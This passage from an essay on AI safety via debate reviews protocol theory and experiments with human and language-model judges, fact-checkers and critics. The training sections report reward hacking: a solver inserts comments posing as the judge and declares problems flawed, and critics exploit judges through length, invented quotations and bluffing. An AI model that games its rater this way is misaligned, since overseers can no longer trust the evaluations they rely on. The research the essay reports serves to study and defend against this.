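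Alice can't honestly defend either answer to a very close question. Suppose 49 of the 99 papers support the assumption, so the right answer is that most don't. An honest count gives this answer a sensitivity of 50. If Alice exaggerates and says that 66 papers don't support the assumption, she passes the test but lies about 16 of them, and a random check catches her 24% of the time. To defend the wrong answer, she could say that 66 papers do support the assumption, which takes 17 lies, and a check would catch her 26% of the time. The right answer therefore has almost no advantage, and if a single debate decides her reward, she does better by exaggerating than by giving an honest count.

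The rule also makes it hard to defend a claim that any one of many items could overturn. In the first archive example, "the archive is sound" requires all 100 records to be clean, so its sensitivity is 100. A single record could also overturn "Record 63 contains the flaw", but the sensitivity of that claim is only 1 because Bob knows which record to check. The rule therefore allows a claim to rest on one fact, as long as everyone can see which fact it is.

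Alice can get a long chain of steps past the limit by splitting it in stages, but this doesn't reduce the work. Suppose all 1,024 steps of a proof must be correct. She can split the proof into four parts, split each of those into four, and so on for five rounds. Each split has a sensitivity of 4, so Bob can't object. But he then needs on the order of 1,024 debates to catch a single false step, as many as there are steps. The same number of debates can cover 9.5 billion final claims if each split is instead a two-thirds majority among 99 claims.

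In the same discussion, Barnes said that prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the examples from 2020, because the stability requirement excludes proofs and other arguments in which errors can add up. She was commenting on the 2025 version, but her objection also applies to the corrected definition and the newer protocol, because an honest debater whose only argument is a long chain of steps can't use either of them efficiently.

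Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical proofs written in a formal language, and using debate for claims that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence. This would help with mathematics but not with long chains of informal judgements, such as the physics arguments.

Independent evidence may help there. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that Alice can build a stable version of her argument if enough independent pieces of evidence support the claims people can judge. The construction uses majority votes to correct errors, an idea that goes back to John von Neumann. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by relying more on separate lines of evidence.

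A judge may find it hard to tell whether the evidence is independent. Sixty-six papers might all use the same faulty dataset, and a judge who reads any one of them might not notice the fault. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person given just three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent. They also leave open how many practical questions have stable arguments.

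## Language-model and human judges with few checks

A judge who inspects a pixel or a bit learns a value that means the same to everyone, but a genuine quotation from a text can still mislead. In the text version of the game, both debaters read a story but the judge doesn't. The judge sees a question, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and any lines they quote from the story.

### What a checked quotation proves

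Debaters could invent quotations, so in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used a program to compare each quotation with the story. The program marked exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified, and the team told the judge to trust only verified quotations. Language-model judges tended to ignore the difference until the team reworded the judges' instructions.

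An exact match proves only that the words occur in the story. The speaker may be lying, the next page may contradict the line, or the full sentence may mean something different from the quoted part. For example, if a story contains the sentence "Nobody on board believed that the captain had sold the map", a debater can quote "the captain had sold the map", and the software will verify it.

An opponent can quote the rest of the sentence, but a lone adviser arguing that the captain is guilty has no reason to. Complete sentences can mislead too. If two characters quarrel once and help each other in ten other scenes, a debater can quote only the quarrel. Verified quotations are therefore selected evidence, like the pixels and records in the earlier games. They also can't show directly that something never happens in the story, so the judge has to rely on the opponent's failure to quote a passage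 where it does.

### Debates about hidden stories

Michael and colleagues ran the first of these experiments to show a clear benefit from debate. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, to argue and judge questions about science-fiction stories. They chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

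Khan and colleagues used the same collection of stories but had language models argue. Their debates lasted three rounds, with at most 900 words in total. They tested both language models and people as judges, and 21 people judged in the final study. These are the judges' accuracies:

| Debaters or adviser | Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
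| GPT-4 | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The first two rows come from Michael and colleagues and the last two from Khan and colleagues. In the debates between people, the judge saw 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% when a person acted as a lone adviser, yet debate produced more accurate verdicts. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge can give weight to a debater's claim even without a quotation, because the opponent would have challenged it if it were false.

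When judges with a human adviser got the answer wrong, the most common reason, accounting for 52% of errors, was that a dishonest adviser had withheld the key evidence. In debates, 46% of errors involved an honest debater who failed to present important evidence, and 25% involved a judge who stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

Debate had no such advantage in the 2023 experiment when GPT-4 did the arguing. GPT-4 quoted much less new material than people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

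The comparison with a lone adviser depends heavily on the rule that the adviser is wrong half of the time. Judges were right 60% of the time when a human adviser argued for the wrong answer, and 74% of the time on average. If exactly half of the advisers argued for the wrong answer, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with the others. With an adviser who was right nine times in ten, the same judges would then be right about 85% of the time, which is roughly their accuracy in debate. This assumes that they would not trust such an adviser more. They would still accept 40% of its false answers, so most of their success would come from the adviser's honesty.

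Kenton and colleagues addressed this by also testing advisers who chose their own answers. The judge was equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen correctly or not. When an opponent argued back, the judge followed a debater's wrong choices much less often and its right choices slightly less often.

Their study used 128 questions from each of nine sets. On three of the sets, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, and on the other six the judge saw everything. Debate beat a lone adviser with an assigned answer on all nine. When the text was hidden, debate also beat having the judge answer without help, though it helped less than letting the judge read the text. When the judge already saw everything, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone, so part of its success with hidden texts probably comes from giving the judge facts it lacked.

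### A few questions to a fact-checker

In the story experiments, the debaters decide which lines the judge sees. In an experiment posted online in 2026 without peer review, the judge chose what to check, and the limit on the number of checks varied.

The experimenter had a language model write page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents, with their governments, histories and conflicts. Each of the 106 questions about these worlds required the judge to combine several facts. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one country's economy compared with its rival's. The correct answer was that it had strengthened it, because the country learned to smelt iron and the rival lost most of its toll income.

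Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters, read the description and argued for opposite answers, making three statements each. The judge, either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, saw only the debate. It could then ask a fact-checker, another copy of the 70B model, whether the description supported a particular assertion. The fact-checker could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

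Each question produced three debates, 318 in all, and both judges ruled on them with budgets of 0, 1, 2 and 5 questions. The 70B judge also had 20 questions in 39 cases. The smaller model ran out of room for text when it tried to ask that many. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won:

| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
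| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not run |

Both judges made more errors with one, two or five questions than with none. The 70B judge made 6 errors in 318 debates with no questions and 28 with one question.

The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without asking questions but wrongly after asking them, and found two main causes for the errors. One, which occurred in about 60% of these cases for the 70B judge, was that the fact-checker rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid and didn't mention any dispute. The fact-checker answered "no", and the judge took this as evidence against the honest debater.

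A different mistake explained about 80% of the 8B judge's cases. The judge confirmed a true statement by the dishonest debater that didn't settle the question, and took this as a reason to believe the debater's whole argument. In the debate about the blockade, for example, a judge might confirm that the country had lost its supply of tin, which would be true whether or not its economy had grown stronger overall.

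A judge who understood the fact-checker's limits would not do worse by using it. Suppose a judge is 98% confident in one debater (odds of 49 to 1) and checks one of that debater's claims, and the fact-checker answers "no". If it gives that answer in 10% of cases where the debater is right about the main question and 60% of cases where the debater is wrong, the "no" divides the odds by six. The judge should still be about 89% confident in the same debater, but a judge who treats "no" as proof of dishonesty changes sides. A fact that the fact-checker would confirm whichever answer to the main question is right, such as the one about the tin, should not change the odds.

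The evidence is suggestive but limited. An increase from 6 errors to 28 would be very unlikely to arise by chance in 318 independent debates, but there were three debates on each question. If all three always ended the same way, there would be only 106 independent cases, and the increase would be of borderline statistical significance. The 8B judge's increase from 18.6% to 21.4% could easily be due to chance even if all 318 debates were independent.

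The perfect score with 20 questions is even weaker evidence. A judge would make no mistakes in 39 cases about 12% of the time if its true error rate were 5.3%, the rate with five questions, and almost half of the time if it were 1.9%, the rate with no questions. We therefore can't tell whether 20 questions are better than none.

The 70B judge also had little room to improve, since it was right 98% of the time before it checked anything. The dishonest debaters may have been unconvincing. In a sample debate about the blockade, the dishonest side accepted its opponent's figures on iron production and argued that they were misleading. Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and more convincing dishonest debaters might have made the checks more useful. A more reliable fact-checker would remove many of the 70B judge's errors, but not those caused by irrelevant facts.

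The honest debater could not choose what the judge checked. The judge had to choose a claim, word a question about it and decide how much the answer mattered, and it could make a mistake at each stage. In cross-examination, by contrast, the opponent points to the disputed step, and the rules determine what follows from the result. The theory of cross-examination allows for noise in the judge's one check, but not for a judge who checks the wrong thing.

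### Critics and a judge who can see the answer

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied judges who saw the whole problem and a proposed solution but were worse than the debaters at solving such problems. The problems were programming tasks and visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer could check.

One model wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the team removed the critic and let the first model defend its solution alone. Neither model had to argue against its own assessment, so the single adviser was a stronger baseline for debate than in the story experiments.

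The team scored the judge by macro-F1 rather than plain accuracy, because a judge who accepts everything can have high accuracy without catching any errors. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge is 80% accurate. The F1 score for incorrect solutions is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's rejections that are justified and the share of incorrect solutions it rejects, so it is low if either share is low. The F1 score for correct solutions is calculated the same way from the judge's acceptances, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The judge who accepts everything scores 89% on correct solutions and zero on incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 44%.

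The team also reviewed samples of the judges' reasoning, to see how often a judge who reached the right verdict had worked anything out for itself:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, lone adviser | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
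| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped three of the five pairs, mostly because judges rejected more of the incorrect solutions. In the other two pairs, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The judges in those pairs did less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and they summarised what the critic said without testing whether it was true.

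Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a programming task in which the program had to build a tree of n connected points whose branch sizes add up to a given number s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which comes from attaching every other point directly to the root. The proposed program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, found that they worked and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the real minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program.

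In the other example, the program gave the wrong answer when its input was 0, and the critic said so. The judge wrote out a table of checks in which the program treated 0 as a special case, but the program contained no such case. Working through its few lines would have revealed the error. The judge accepted the program with high confidence.

The pairs differed in more than checking. In the three that benefited, the critic was also better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, while in the other two it was about equally good. Both conditions held only in those three pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Those pairs were also the most capable, so general ability might explain both conditions. The size of the gain also depends on how the judge's instructions are worded. With a simpler instruction, the advantage for the larger Qwen pair fell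 from 14.0 points to 7.3, mainly because the judge did better with the lone adviser.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the team removed the later speeches, judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases. These judges had the complete solution from the start, so one good objection was enough to show them where to look. In the debates about hidden stories, stopping after one round was a common cause of error because a later round could reveal a passage the judge had never seen.

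Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend two tests before anyone relies on a critic. On a small set of problems with known answers, the critic should outperform the unaided judge, and the judge's written reasoning should show the judge checking the critic's claims. They think more rounds of debate are unlikely to help if either test fails.

### People who check for themselves

Looking things up doesn't always help human judges recognize wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues (AAAI 2026) found that participants became more confident in an AI system's answers after doing their own research, even when the answers were wrong.

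Useful research should make people more confident in right answers and less confident in wrong ones. If someone's confidence rises from 70% to 80% whether the answer is right or wrong, the research has not helped them tell the two apart. One explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight. A person who starts out thinking an answer is probably right may search for support, find some, and stop.

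The story experiments hardly tested judges with strong prior opinions. In 91% of the cases that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge began with a belief between 45% and 55%, because the judge had not read the story. The team lists strong prior opinions as something it did not study. Someone using an AI system that is usually right would normally start with more trust in its answer.

As in the archive example, an opponent could help by naming the page that contradicts what the judge believes. But the judge must then read that page with an open mind. The judge who invented a special case for 0 did not keep an open mind, even after the critic had identified the problem.

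### Debaters optimised against the judge

In most of these experiments, the debaters were ordinary models following instructions. Training them to debate would reward whatever persuades the judge, which could make them better at finding real errors or at exploiting the judge's mistakes.

An easy way to imitate this pressure is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n versions of an argument and the experimenters keep the one that scores highest for persuasiveness. Khan and colleagues used up to 16 versions and had a language model without access to the story choose among them. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because persuasion helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. More persuasive lone advisers made the judge less accurate. On a wider range of questions, Kenton and colleagues found that best-of-n selection had little effect,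 but that stronger debater models made judges somewhat more accurate.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied in 2026 how this pressure affects selection accuracy, the share of the debaters' own answers that are true. For each problem, the group had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model scored every exchange. Each problem took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500.

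With all the scores in hand, the group could calculate what debaters of any strength would choose. Rank the N solutions from worst to best by the judge's score. A debater who draws n of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best will end up with the solution of rank r with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With 50 solutions, a debater picks the judge's favourite 2% of the time with one draw and 18% of the time with ten. The same formula works for critics if the ranking is reversed.

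On programming problems with no critic, solutions that won more often were correct less often, so selection exploited the judge's errors. Adding a critic prevented this, and adding a reply to the critic raised accuracy further. On logic puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. On formal mathematical proofs, a critic helped, but adding a reply made the results worse.

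Choosing the most damaging critique, however, did not measurably improve on using an ordinary one. This matches Elasky and colleagues' finding that a single independent critique provides most of the benefit. The main tests used only 28 problems, and the estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from training critics. The group suggests that a stronger critic may become useful only when the other side has learned to defeat an ordinary one.

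In one of the group's examples, a critic won with a faulty objection. A program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree. A weak critic failed to find a case where the formula was wrong, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critic chose a tree with two points attached to a centre. Its objection was that the formula gave 6 when the right answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

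The formula gives 6, but the right answer is 5. From the centre, the walk takes one step to reach an outer point and, on average, four more to reach the other. The critic was right that the formula fails, but its own figure was also wrong. The judge reached the right verdict without catching that mistake. It had to answer with a single word, so it could not write out a calculation. On programming problems, though, letting the judge reason first made little difference to the group's results.

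### Training the debaters

Best-of-n selection leaves the model unchanged, whereas Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model is trained with rewards based on another model's ratings. The trained model can raise its reward by exploiting the rater's errors, which researchers call reward hacking.

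The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was the judge. Like the frozen judge in the image experiments, it did not learn from the debates. The judge voted eight times, independently, on whether each solution was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the trained model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The team used the true answers only to measure the results, not for training.

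Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. It learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic, and by 60% through training it did this almost every time. It also began to declare that problems were flawed. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained accurate for much longer.

The solver's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The gain at the peak is modest. The team considers it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because someone without the true answers could not tell when to stop training.

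The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, critiques grew longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. The team limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. They believe players trained with debate will usually learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also report that Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time and saw solvers improve while critics learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

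The team then weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The judge's accuracy then fell more quickly, but letting the solver reply to the critic made the solver almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. So, at least with a weak judge, later speeches can matter in training even if they rarely change a verdict when ordinary models argue.

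The weakened judge also encouraged bluffing. The critic regularly invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the problem, putting its claims in bold or capital letters. The judge believed many of these claims even though it could see the solution. Software that checks quotations, as in the story experiments, would have caught the invented ones without using any of the judge's attention, but it would have missed genuine lines that the critic misinterpreted.

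A further test suggests that the judge limits what a critic can learn. The team trained the critic on fixed solutions using the true answers. It learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct when that was its task, but improved only slowly when its task was to convince the judge of the truth. The team suspects that the judge was too hard to sway, or its verdicts too noisy, for the critic to learn what would persuade it.
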